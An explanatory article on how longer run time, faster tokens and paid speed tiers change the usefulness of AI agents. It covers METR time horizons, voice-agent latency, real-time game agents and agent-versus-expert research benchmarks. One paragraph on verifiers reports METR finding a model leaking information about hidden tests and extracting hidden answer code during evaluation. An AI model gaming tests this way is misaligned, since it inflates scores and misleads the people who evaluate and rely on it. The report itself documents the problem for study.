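# How extended computation time changes the usefulness of AI capabilities

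## What more time means for an AI system

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being roughly a short word or part of one. Everything it does for a user, from a one-line reply to a finished computer program, is made of these tokens, so how much it can do on a task depends partly on how long the user will wait. A model can be worth paying for when it has hours to do a job, even if it would be worthless for that job with only a second. A voice assistant has about a second to respond, while an agent, which is a language model run in a loop with tools so that it can act, see the result and continue, may work for hours or days.

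Suppose a large program contains a fault, and its test suite (a collection of automatic checks) takes ten minutes to run. In one second, a model that writes 80 tokens a second produces a few dozen words. It has no time to open the program's files or run a test, so it can only guess, and the guess will almost certainly be wrong. If the same model has a day, and each attempt takes ten minutes of reading and writing and another ten of testing, it can make 72 attempts, using the error messages from earlier ones. If attempt 40 passes the tests, the program is repaired after 13 hours and 20 minutes, without any improvement in the model itself.

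A commenter on the blog post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* recalls that chess software on consumer machines in 1997 could match the top human players if it had orders of magnitude more time per game than they did. With equal time, it was clearly weaker. That hardly mattered to someone who was willing to leave the computer running overnight on a single position.

### Clock time, human time, tokens and money

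"The AI worked on it for a day" is an incomplete description. Wall-clock time is the time between giving a system a task and getting its result. Human time is the working time a skilled person would need for the same task without AI help. The token count measures how much text the model read and wrote during the run, and the cost is the money spent on it. In the example of the faulty program, the wall-clock time was a little over thirteen hours. The human time would depend on the programmer. Someone who knew the code might find the fault in a morning, while someone who had never seen it might need a week.

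These quantities can easily differ in practice. OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous agent work as one agent workday, and its researchers had reached 5.7 of these per person per day by October 2026, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). They could fit more than 45 hours of agent work into a 24-hour day because over two thirds of them ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least sixteen. In the same month, usage at list prices was $2,400 a day for the median researcher and $23,000 at the 90th percentile, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). None of these figures measures how long the work would have taken a human, so 45 agent hours are not necessarily equivalent to 45 hours of a researcher's labour.

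The claim that extra time produces better work only makes sense when a system is compared with itself, because a different model may do better in less time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test in which a model operates a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The times come from the company's own simulations.

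### A simple model of the time a run takes

For a single run, the wall-clock time T is

T = n/s + W

where n is the number of tokens in the longest serial chain, s is the speed in tokens per second, and W is the time that this chain spends waiting for tools and tests. Serial steps must wait for one another. Parallel steps can run at once on separate copies of the model, and they add nothing to n unless they form the longest chain. Ten agents that each write a million tokens side by side take as long as one of them does, though their user pays for ten million tokens.

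At 80 tokens a second, a full 24 hours gives 86,400 × 80, or about 6.9 million tokens. That is a ceiling for one chain that never waits. In the example of the faulty program half of the run is waiting, so a day yields about 3.5 million. Doubling the token speed then helps less than one might expect: twelve hours of writing shrink to six, the twelve hours of waiting stay, and the same work takes eighteen hours. Twice the speed has saved a quarter of the time. Even an infinitely fast model would only halve it. (Computer scientists know this arithmetic as Amdahl's law.)

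Speeding up the tests can increase the number of attempts more than speeding up the model. Doubling the token speed cuts each attempt from twenty minutes to fifteen and raises the number of attempts in a day from 72 to 96. Cutting the test suite from ten minutes to one, at the original token speed, raises it to about 130.

The 80 tokens a second are an assumption, and a processor's clock speed is a poor guide to the real number. Graphics processors, the chips that run most large language models, tick about a billion times a second, while the connections in a brain fire between one and a hundred times, but this doesn't mean that an AI works millions of times faster than a person. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why, using the delays in an older Nvidia chip, the A100. Reaching even the nearest memory cache takes about 30 ticks. A matrix multiplication, the basic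 operation of a language model, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and about 100 microseconds to use the chip efficiently. A typical large model has around 100 layers, each with at least two such multiplications in a row. One token therefore takes 200 × 100 microseconds, or 20 milliseconds, so the model can write about 50 tokens a second.

Newer chips and better software change that number, but each token still has to wait for the one before it. During those 20 milliseconds, the chip can work on many other requests. The system's latency, the delay before it responds, hardly improves, but its throughput, the amount of work all its parallel copies complete per unit of time, can be enormous.

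### How a system spends its time

The simplest way for a model to use more time is to reason for longer, writing out intermediate steps before it commits to an answer. The steps are serial, since each builds on the earlier ones, and the model spends almost none of the time waiting. Longer reasoning also brings in no new information, so if the model misread the task in the first minute, it may spend the next hour elaborating the misreading.

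Trying and repairing gets around that by using a verifier outside the model. A verifier is anything that checks a result, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a simulator or a person. The agent submits an attempt to the verifier and uses the verdict to try again. This process is also serial, because the second attempt depends on what went wrong with the first, and here W can easily exceed n/s.

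The loop is only as good as its verifier, because more time with a verifier that leaks answers or information about its tests can raise the score without improving the program. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, met this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. Many benchmarks calculate the final score with hidden tests that the agent cannot see or run while it works. METR (2026) found that in one task the model put code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more such cheating from this model than from any other public model it had run on the same agent software.

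A system can also make several attempts at a task and choose the best. Running the attempts in parallel costs more money but adds little wall-clock time, apart from the time needed to choose. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of six would succeed about 98% of the time. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Six attempts and a faultless choice among them would therefore solve only about two thirds of these tasks. Where a model always fails, repetition doesn't help, so the extra time has to go into something that changes the attempt.

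Finally, many agents can work on parts of one job in parallel, but someone or something has to plan the division beforehand and combine the results afterwards. If a job would take one agent ten hours, including two for planning and one for combining the results, seven agents sharing the other seven hours evenly would finish it in four. Adding more agents could never bring the total below three hours. Some jobs need hardly any planning or combining. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are, in METR's terms, a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR's standard example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

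### Human time as a yardstick

Wall-clock time is a poor measure of a task's difficulty because it depends on the chip, the provider and the setup. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo made an early proposal for a better measure. He put artificial general intelligence (AGI), often discussed as a single threshold, on a scale. He called a system a "t-AGI" if it outperforms most human experts at most kinds of mental work when the experts have only time t for each task. A one-second AGI would have to recognise objects in images and answer trivia. A one-hour AGI would sit exams and do most of the separate tasks in white-collar jobs, and a one-month AGI would found a startup or write an operating system. Ngo thought the systems of the day were one-second AGIs and close to being one-minute AGIs.

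The limit t applies only to the humans. Ngo set aside how many copies of the AI run and for how long, because he expected that a system able to do a task at all would almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power to do it. One commenter doubted that running time could make up for missing ability. If GPT-4 cannot answer a question in string theory in five minutes, he wrote, it probably cannot answer it in a thousand years either. He described spending a month on a new kind of laser sensor, developing concepts that existed nowhere on the internet, and thought language models would remain unable to do this sort of work without new algorithms. Ngo replied that this already followed from his scale, since a month of novel research requires a one-month AGI.

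METR's measurements bear on the disagreement about what lets a system make progress with more time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that a model completes half the time. The paper found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, to around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. It attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. That fits an earlier remark in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. An agent that cannot recover from an error gains little from a longer run, because it spends the extra hours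 working from a mistake it hasn't fixed.

To fit the horizon, METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task, and falls back on expert estimates or the times from its own trial runs where it has no reliable timings. It then runs each model on each task six times inside a scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools and memory. Every run has a token limit and a time limit, which is the wall-clock time the agent may use, whether or not it uses it all. The last step, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out, is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time. One can write the fitted curve as

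p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task of human time t, and b is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% horizon. For 80% success, (t/h)^b must equal 1/4. With b = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one.

A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean the agent works for two hours. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer steps. It does not report exact machine times because they vary too much with the provider and setup. Measuring tasks in human time also makes very different tasks comparable, and human time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed.

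When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. Tasks that a model nearly always solves provide little information about where its fitted curve crosses 50%, so once the crossing point moves beyond most of the suite, the estimate depends on a few long tasks.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Forecasters claim even longer horizons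 for software tasks where the agent can check its own results easily and often. Models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

Equal steps along the scale also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. In that fit, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

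METR's human timings come from people who are new to the task, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelancer. A professional who knows the project would often need far less time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used records of real work inside two AI companies to estimate the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward for unclear tasks and faulty tools. The horizons he extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He cites an estimate that unfamiliarity might account for a factor of ten. Part of the remaining gap may come from the extrapolation, which relies on a general capability index instead of measured runs, but messy work probably explains much of it. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

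### When a result is useful

A horizon describes what a model can do, but someone assigning a particular task needs to know whether the result will be useful. A result is useful if it is good enough for its purpose, arrives before its deadline, and costs less than the alternative, including the time and cost of checking it.

To put invented prices on the faulty program example, the day's run might cost $300 in tokens, and an engineer at $100 an hour might spend two hours checking that the repair is sound, for a total of $500. The run was worth it if the same engineer would otherwise have spent two eight-hour days on the fault, at $1,600. It was not worth it if she would have found the fault in three hours, at $300, even if the repair was impressive. Failed runs also cost money, so it is fairer to compare her wages with the cost per accepted result.

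How good a result must be depends on the job. A rough repair may be enough for a program that one person uses at home, but the same repair in a hospital's records system may need days of review, which would cancel out the saving. Deadlines are less flexible. A flawless reply to a telephone caller is useless if it arrives thirty seconds late, even if it cost nothing.

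## Answers needed within seconds: speech, moving environments and paid speed

A telephone caller notices a delay long before thirty seconds have passed. In ordinary conversation, the gap between one speaker and the next is typically about a fifth of a second, which is possible only because people prepare their reply while they are still listening. A model that writes 50 tokens a second produces ten in that time, which is enough to start a sentence but hardly enough to work out what it should say.

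### Speech

Older voice systems lost much of their time before the language model started. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, describe the earlier design at OpenAI, where they work. Before the large model could begin, a small model called a turn detector had to guess when the user had finished speaking. The system cut the user off if the guess came too early, and the answer felt sluggish if it came too late. In the oldest version, separate programs for transcribing the speech, composing an answer and reading it aloud also had to wait for one another.

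Newer models take in and produce sound directly, but they still leave longer gaps than people do. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three such systems, from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The fastest, OpenAI's, had a delay of 0.90 seconds. For a later OpenAI model, BestHub's *How GPT‑Realtime‑2 Leverages GPT‑5‑Level Reasoning to Redefine Voice AI Architecture* reports 1.12 seconds before the first sound at the lowest reasoning setting and 2.33 seconds at a high one. If those second-hand figures are right, the extra reasoning adds 1.2 seconds, about six times the usual human gap.

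*τ-Voice* also measured how much worse agents perform when they have to work by voice. It used 278 customer service tasks from an existing text benchmark: 114 for a shop, 114 for a telephone company and 50 for an airline. A simulated customer calls, for example to return a jigsaw puzzle or change a flight. The customer and the agent exchange audio in 200-millisecond slices, so either can interrupt the other. Afterwards, a program checks whether the company's database is in the correct state, and a language model checks whether the agent gave the customer the required information.

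GPT-5 with reasoning completed 85% of the tasks by text. The voice agents completed 31% to 51% when the customer spoke clearly, with an American accent and no background noise. With noise, varied accents and interruptions, they completed 26% to 38%. The authors reviewed 91 failed calls and attributed 79% to 90% of the failures to the agent rather than to the simulated customer.

A comparison in *τ-voice*, a paper from Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, helps show how much of this gap comes from lack of time to think. GPT-4.1, a text model that does not reason before answering, scores 54%, only three points above the best voice agent in clean conditions. GPT-4.1 therefore trails GPT-5, a text model that does reason, by most of the same 34 points as the voice agent. But GPT-5 is also newer and better than GPT-4.1 in other ways, so thinking time can't account for all of the difference.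 Noise, accents and interruptions lowered the best agent's score by another 13 points, and it is not obvious that more time would recover them.

Speed also came with its own mistakes. OpenAI's agent was the quickest and always responded when it should, but it scored 6% on selectivity, the ability to ignore a cough or a remark meant for someone else. xAI's agent completed the most tasks but also interrupted most often.

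Those three systems came out between December 2025 and February 2026, and their scores are already dated. According to Sierra, the best voice result rose from 30% for an August 2025 OpenAI model to 67% in about eight months. *DuplexWorld* (2026), which presents a newer benchmark with 156 scenarios, cites how much voice agents have improved since the earlier tests as one reason for creating it.

A voice agent can gain time by talking while another model works on the answer. OpenAI's GPT-Live does this. Its voice model listens and speaks at the same time, so it doesn't need a turn detector. When a question needs reasoning or a search, the voice model passes it to a larger model and continues the conversation until the result arrives. Because the two models run on separate paths, a slow database can delay the answer but cannot make the voice stutter.

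Uberti and Malkani concede that the voice model "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response", and their team also worked to shorten the wait. The system loads the conversation into the larger model when the call starts, so that the model doesn't have to read it all when the first hard question comes. The team also adjusted the reasoning effort and the length of answers to get results sooner, which suggests that even this system gives up some depth of reasoning for speed.

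OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that GPT‑Live‑1 placed first on Tau3, a set of spoken customer service tests, with GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort as the larger model. The voice layer costs five cents a minute, and the larger model's work costs extra.

### Environments that move

In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three games that keep running while the model thinks. In Freeway, the agent crosses several lanes of traffic. In Snake, it eats apples that soon disappear, and has to avoid obstacles and its own growing body. In Overcooked, it makes soup with a partner who follows a script. If the agent has not chosen a move when the next step is due, the game uses a default move. For example, the snake keeps going in the same direction, or the cook stands still.

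The researchers measured time in tokens so the results would not depend on their hardware. The game advances one step for every 32,000, 16,000, 8,000 or 4,000 tokens the agent generates, and fewer tokens per step mean more time pressure. Scores run from 0 to 1, and each agent played 32 times in each setting.

The researchers compared three kinds of agent, using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The quick agent uses V3, which answers without long reasoning, and picks a move at every step. The planning agent uses R1, which reasons until it has a plan, often over several steps of the game, and then carries out a sequence of moves. The combined agent, AgileThinker, runs both models in parallel. Towards the end of each step, its quick model reads the current state of the game and whatever the planner has written so far, even if the plan is unfinished, and chooses a move.

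With 32,000 tokens per step, the planning agent scored 0.92 and the combined agent 0.90, so adding a quick model didn't help when time was plentiful. With 4,000 tokens per step, the planning agent fell to 0.05 and the combined agent to 0.58. Even when the planner's reasoning was sound, its plan could steer the snake into a wall because the snake had moved by the time the plan was ready.

The quick agent's performance held steady under time pressure, as expected from its design, but its score fell from 0.89 at the easiest game level to 0.15 at the hardest. The combined agent's score fell less, from 0.88 to 0.50. In one game of Snake, the quick agent went straight for the nearest apple and trapped itself three steps later. The planner had predicted that trap, and the combined agent avoided it.

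When the researchers ran the slow model, R1, and stopped it when time ran out, it scored 0.01, against 0.39 for V3. Reasoning that stops halfway usually contains no move to play. The combined agent can make some use of it only because a second model reads the unfinished reasoning and chooses the move.

Finally, the researchers repeated the comparison on a real clock, with a step every six minutes:

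| Game | Combined agent | Quick agent | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Freeway | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Snake | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

Six minutes per move is very slow for a test described as real time. DeepSeek's service needed about 0.047 seconds per token, so even the hardest setting, 4,000 tokens, allows about three minutes per move. The experiments show what happens when an environment changes faster than a model can reason, but they don't show that any of these agents could play the games at normal speed, let alone drive a car. The comparison also gives every agent the same time but not the same amount of computation, because the combined agent runs two models at once.

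*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) examines how models learn to reason. In conventional training, the environment doesn't change until the model acts. This suits programming and most computer use, where little happens until someone types, but it gives the model no practice in acting before its information is out of date. The paper instead sets out a formal model in which the state can change while the agent reasons, and each action takes effect as soon as the agent produces it.

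Faster hardware reduces the same time pressure without any change to the agent. OpenAI advertises 750 tokens a second for its fastest service. At that speed, 8,000 tokens take eleven seconds instead of six minutes, and a one-second pause in a telephone call allows 750 tokens of reasoning, compared with perhaps 50 on an ordinary service.

### Paying for speed

Providers let customers pay more to run the same model on a faster service, or switch to a model that is faster because it is smaller or does less reasoning.

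Anthropic's *Fast mode*, which is of the first kind, offers up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second from the same model, with no change in its capabilities. It barely shortens the wait for the first token, so it helps much more with a long answer than with a short spoken one. OpenAI's *Fast mode* offers the same speedup, at twice the standard price for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also has a faster tier, Ultrafast, which runs on Cerebras chips. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gave its speed as up to 14 times the standard for GPT-5.6 Sol, and noted that real-time speed had until then typically meant choosing a smaller or more specialised model.

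OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes Codex-Spark as a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, that writes more than 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware. OpenAI calls its performance on two programming benchmarks strong, but does not claim that it equals the full model. By default, Codex-Spark makes small edits, and it runs no tests unless the user asks, so some of its speed comes from leaving the checking to the user.

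The prices below come from the providers' pages, including OpenAI's *Flagship models*, and are in dollars per million tokens that the model reads and writes.

| Service | Model | Speed | Price (read / written) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fast mode | Claude Opus 5.5, unchanged | up to 2.5 times standard | $8 / $40 |
| Anthropic, fast mode | Claude Fable 5.2, unchanged | up to 2.5 times standard | $16 / $80 |
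| OpenAI, Fast mode | GPT-5.6 Sol, unchanged | up to 2.5 times standard | $8 / $40 |
| OpenAI, Ultrafast | GPT-6.2 Astra, unchanged | no figure for this model | $24 / $120 until 28 February 2027, then $48 / $240 |
| OpenAI, Codex-Spark | smaller than GPT-5.3-Codex | over 1,000 tokens a second | none given at launch |

Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for Claude Code, its programming agent, says that a user who switches to fast mode in the middle of a conversation pays the full fast-mode price for the model to reread the whole conversation. For a 500,000-token conversation on Opus 5.5, this costs $4, before any charge for the model's output.

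### Waiting for the answer or coming back later

Whether the faster service is worth its price depends mostly on what the user does while waiting. A programmer might ask GPT-5.6 Sol for a change to her code and watch the screen until it arrives. OpenAI's Ultrafast figures imply a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second, so if the answer takes 5,400 tokens, including the reasoning, she waits about 100 seconds. Fast mode, at its maximum of 2.5 times the standard speed, cuts this to about 40 seconds.

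At the standard rates of $4 and $20, the model's writing costs about 11 cents. If it also has to read 50,000 tokens of existing code, that adds 20 cents. Fast mode doubles the total, so she pays an extra 31 cents for her minute. In general, the hourly wage at which the faster service breaks even is

w = (m − 1) × C / h

where C is the cost of the answer at standard speed, m is how many times as much the faster service costs, and h is the number of hours saved. Here it comes to about $18.50. An engineer on $100 an hour who waits for forty such answers a day would save 40 minutes, worth $67, for about $12.

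The threshold rises to about $33 if the real speed-up is only 1.5. It falls towards $6.50, the figure for the writing alone, if the code is already in the provider's cache, because reading it again is then much cheaper. A slow test suite doesn't change the threshold, since the tests take equally long either way, though she may notice the saved minute less. The calculation also treats a minute of waiting as a minute lost, so it overstates the benefit if she answers her email in the meantime and understates it if she loses her train of thought.

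Prices matter more than any of this. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that Anthropic charged up to six times the standard rate for the same 2.5-fold speedup when it introduced fast mode for Opus 4.6. At those prices, with the same token counts and standard speed, the threshold would have been about $115 an hour, so fast mode would not have been worth buying for the engineer whose time is worth $100 an hour.

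Ultrafast should be compared with Fast mode, which already saves most of the time. If Ultrafast ran fourteen times faster than standard, the answer would arrive in seven seconds instead of Fast mode's 40. OpenAI charges three times the standard price for Ultrafast on its GPT-6.2 models until the end of February 2027. At that price, saving the extra 33 seconds is worthwhile for someone who earns more than $34 an hour. In March the price rises to six times the standard, which raises the threshold to $135 an hour and makes Fast mode the better choice for the same engineer.

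Suppose she instead hands over the same forty changes as one job at six in the evening and reads the result the next morning. The model takes 67 minutes to write them at standard speed and 27 in Fast mode. The extra $12 for Fast mode saves none of her time, so it isn't worth paying at any wage. If anything, she should want a slower, cheaper service. OpenAI offers one on several newer models, with 30% off eligible background requests for a two-hour completion window and 40% off for an eight-hour one. A 40% discount would cut the price of her overnight job from about $12 to $7.40, less than a third of what the same tokens cost in Fast mode.

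Anthropic follows the same logic in recommending fast mode for live debugging and rapid code changes, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks. The exception is a delegated task whose result someone or something is waiting for. During an outage, for example, the value of speed depends on what each minute of downtime costs the business, which can be far more than an engineer's wage.

Enough speed can also turn a delegated job into an interactive one. OpenAI's researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning. The company says Ultrafast is beginning to let them go through several rounds in a working day. This works only where the model spends most of the night generating text, because a faster model does not make the experiments themselves finish sooner.

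## Research tasks at 2, 8 and 32 hours: AI agents against human experts

METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared AI agents with human experts on seven machine-learning engineering tasks, giving both the same amount of time. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent.

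People probably made better use of time than the AI agents of 2024, but the comparison is weaker evidence of this than it appears from the figures, mainly because nobody worked for 32 hours.

### The tasks and the scoring

The human results come from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. In one environment, Optimise LLM Foundry, they had to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model a little further) without changing its behaviour. The original script takes about 300 seconds, and a reference solution that a person wrote in advance takes 94. Anyone working on the task can change the code, time a run and try again.

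The score places each result between the starting code and the reference solution:

score = (y − y₀) / (y₁ − y₀)

where y is the result, y₀ is the result of the starting code and y₁ that of the reference solution. Unchanged code scores 0 and a solution as good as the reference scores 1. In this environment y is the logarithm of the running time, so a script that takes 168 seconds scores 0.5, and each halving of the time adds about 0.6. Of the experts' attempts, 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the reference.

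### How short attempts add up to 32 hours

Every human attempt lasted eight hours, so the two-hour result is the score an expert had reached by that point. The 32-hour result is the best of four attempts, usually by four different people. The agents' 32-hour result is also the best of several separate attempts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied this procedure to its own models. The agent makes 24 two-hour runs in each environment. A program then repeatedly draws 16 of them at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the highest score in each draw.

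People improved between two and eight hours by staying with a problem, but the improvement between eight and 32 hours comes from taking the best result from several people. Simple statistics would account for some of that later improvement. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of four attempts is on average 1.03 standard deviations above a single attempt, and the best of 16 is 1.77 above. Between eight and 32 hours, people go from one attempt to the best of four, a gain of 1.03 standard deviations, while an agent with two-hour runs goes from the best of four to the best of 16, a gain of only 0.74. Scores probably also vary more between experts than between runs of one model, which would make the human gain larger still.

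Splitting the time into separate runs nevertheless suited the agents of 2024. They could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, so they got through their first ideas early, but then they often failed to build on their work or respond to an unexpected result. Because they mostly stayed with the same idea in a longer run, starting again helped by giving them a different one. The experts took longer to produce anything, but they could use each failed test to decide what to try next.

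Taking the best of several attempts only works if someone can tell which one is best. In the Scaling Law Experiment environment, the agent cannot see its score, so Google DeepMind uses the average of the runs instead of the maximum, and making sixteen attempts does not raise the expected score. In the other environments, a single lucky run can greatly affect the result, because the best of the 24 runs appears in about half of all random draws of 16.

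### Do people make better use of time?

Human experts need time to read the instructions and the code before they can work on a solution. If this takes an expert 90 minutes, a two-hour limit leaves her 30 minutes for the solution, while an eight-hour limit leaves six and a half hours, thirteen times as much. Her score would then rise steeply between two and eight hours even if she used each working hour no better than the agent did. An expert who already knew the code would do better at two hours and improve less afterwards, so both the agents' early lead and the experts' later catching up would shrink.

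The samples are also small. People made seventy-one attempts across seven environments, or about ten per environment. The best of four drawn from ten depends heavily on the strongest one or two people. Newer models have been measured on even fewer tasks. A commenter on *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time* cautioned against reading much into o3's weak RE-Bench result because it came from five tasks.

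The choice of tasks probably favoured the agents. Every environment has a numerical score that a program can calculate, which lets agents benefit from many quick attempts. Researchers spend much of their time deciding which question to pursue, and no such score exists for that decision. AI companies can also train their models on scorable tasks. For that reason, a commenter on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* guessed that progress on them would be about twice as fast as on realistic work. If he is right, newer agents could overtake the experts on RE-Bench long before they do so in actual research.

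### Newer agents on the same tasks

On these tasks, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives an average score of 1.27 for that model in Deep Think mode, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In Optimise LLM Foundry, the newer model cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47. That is twice as fast as the human baseline, which Google DeepMind describes as double the baseline score. Because the scale is logarithmic, the score would be about 1.6.

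An average above 1 is better than the reference solution, which three quarters of the experts' attempts failed to match in a working day. However, Google's earlier test used the human results from 2024 rather than new ones, and it left out two of the seven environments because they need internet access. No run within its 32 hours lasted longer than two hours, so the test can't show whether a newer agent would do better by working on one solution for a day than by starting again. Google still put Gemini 3.1 Pro below the level at which it would warn that a model might soon automate AI research.

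METR has since used RE-Bench as one of three task sets for estimating time horizons. In those estimates, people and agents no longer work under the same time limit.

### Four times as long to write a training task

Two benchmarks from 2026 vary the agent's time but don't test people. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can write practice tasks for training another model. Each task needs a program that checks the answer, and it must be hard enough that the model sometimes fails but not so hard that it always does.

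The agent receives an existing task and the records of six attempts at it by DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model to be trained. It then has to write a new task that tests the same weaknesses. One original task required a customer's email and a short summary of it in a chat channel, and DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded in all six attempts. An agent running on Kimi K3 turned this into a task in which the model has to work out which critical incidents in a pile of overnight alerts are still open. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved that version in two of six attempts.

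The score is a product of three terms:

score = gate × difficulty × quality

The gate is 0 if the new task has any of eight defects, such as a checker that accepts wrong answers or an old problem with the names changed. Otherwise it is 1. Difficulty is 1 if DeepSeek's model solves the new task between one and four times out of six, and 0 otherwise. Quality depends on how many of the original task's tricky decisions the new one also forces the model to make, with full marks for about 60% of them. Claude Opus 5 judges the gate and quality, while the new task's own checker determines difficulty.

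With 45 minutes, the best of five agents scored 0.184. The main obstacle was getting the difficulty right, since only 15% to 25% of the new tasks fell in the required range. An agent has to test how hard its task is by running DeepSeek's model on it, then change the task and test it again. Luo and colleagues found that all five agents tended to spend most of the session reading the old records and leave this testing to the last few minutes. They would test the task once, make a large change and hand it in without testing it again. A single success doesn't show whether the model solves a task every time or only half the time.

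The researchers then gave the Kimi K3 agent 180 minutes:

| | 45 minutes | 180 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Office workflows | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Software and command-line work | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Scientific computing | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Overall score | 0.184 | 0.541 |
| Minutes of agent time per usable task | 244 | 230 |
| Cost per usable task | $11.88 | $12.62 |

The overall score nearly tripled, but the session time needed per usable task hardly changed. The longer sessions averaged 139 minutes, about as long as three short ones. Three short sessions would yield 0.56 usable tasks on average, and one long session yields 0.60. That difference matters little to a company that buys training tasks by the thousand. The long session is better for someone who needs a new task based on one particular original, because it succeeds about 60% of the time. At least one of three short sessions would succeed about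 46% of the time, if every original were equally hard to work from.

The longer sessions may have been more expensive, compared with the shorter ones, than the near-equal cost figures show. Those figures exclude what the agent spent on running DeepSeek's model, and an agent with more time for testing presumably ran it more often.

The agent also used its maximum reasoning effort in the 180-minute sessions but the default in the 45-minute sessions, so some of the improvement may come from harder thinking per step. Luo and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that the score rises, not as a measurement of how much. The comparison covers one agent and 24 original tasks, with two sessions counted for each. Scores improved in all three kinds of work, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise, though it could have affected the exact factor.

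### From four minutes to twenty

*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) tested ten open models under much shorter time limits, on four data science competitions from the website Kaggle. The agent receives a table of past cases, for example a bank's customers and whether they left, and must train a program that predicts the outcome for new ones. It has 4, 10 or 20 minutes to read the task, write the code, train the program and submit its predictions. It has no internet access and cannot see the correct answers used for the final score.

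Testing ten models on four competitions gives 40 curves of performance against time limit, where each point is the median of five successful runs. In 23 curves, performance never fell as the limit rose. If time made no difference and the three results on each curve fell in random order, about seven curves would look like this. More time therefore seems to help, but in the other 17 curves the agent did worse with a longer limit than with a shorter one at least once.

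The gains can also be tiny. In a competition to forecast shop visitor numbers, the best model, MiniMax-M2.1, reduced its error by 1.6% when its time limit rose from 240 to 600 seconds. The next ten minutes reduced it by another 0.4%. A standard method achieves most of the possible accuracy on such a problem within four minutes, and there may be little left to gain. Weaker agents could still do badly with more time. With the full 1,200 seconds, GLM 4.7 Flash had a median error about 64% higher than MiniMax's in the same competition.

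Pinchuk also reports that average performance rises with the time limit, but this average is a poor measure of absolute improvement because scores are scaled separately for each competition and time limit, from 0 for the worst model to 1 for the best. If every model improved by the same amount, none of these scores would change. The average can also rise because the worst model has fallen further behind. The count of 23 out of 40 avoids this problem because it compares each model's original results.

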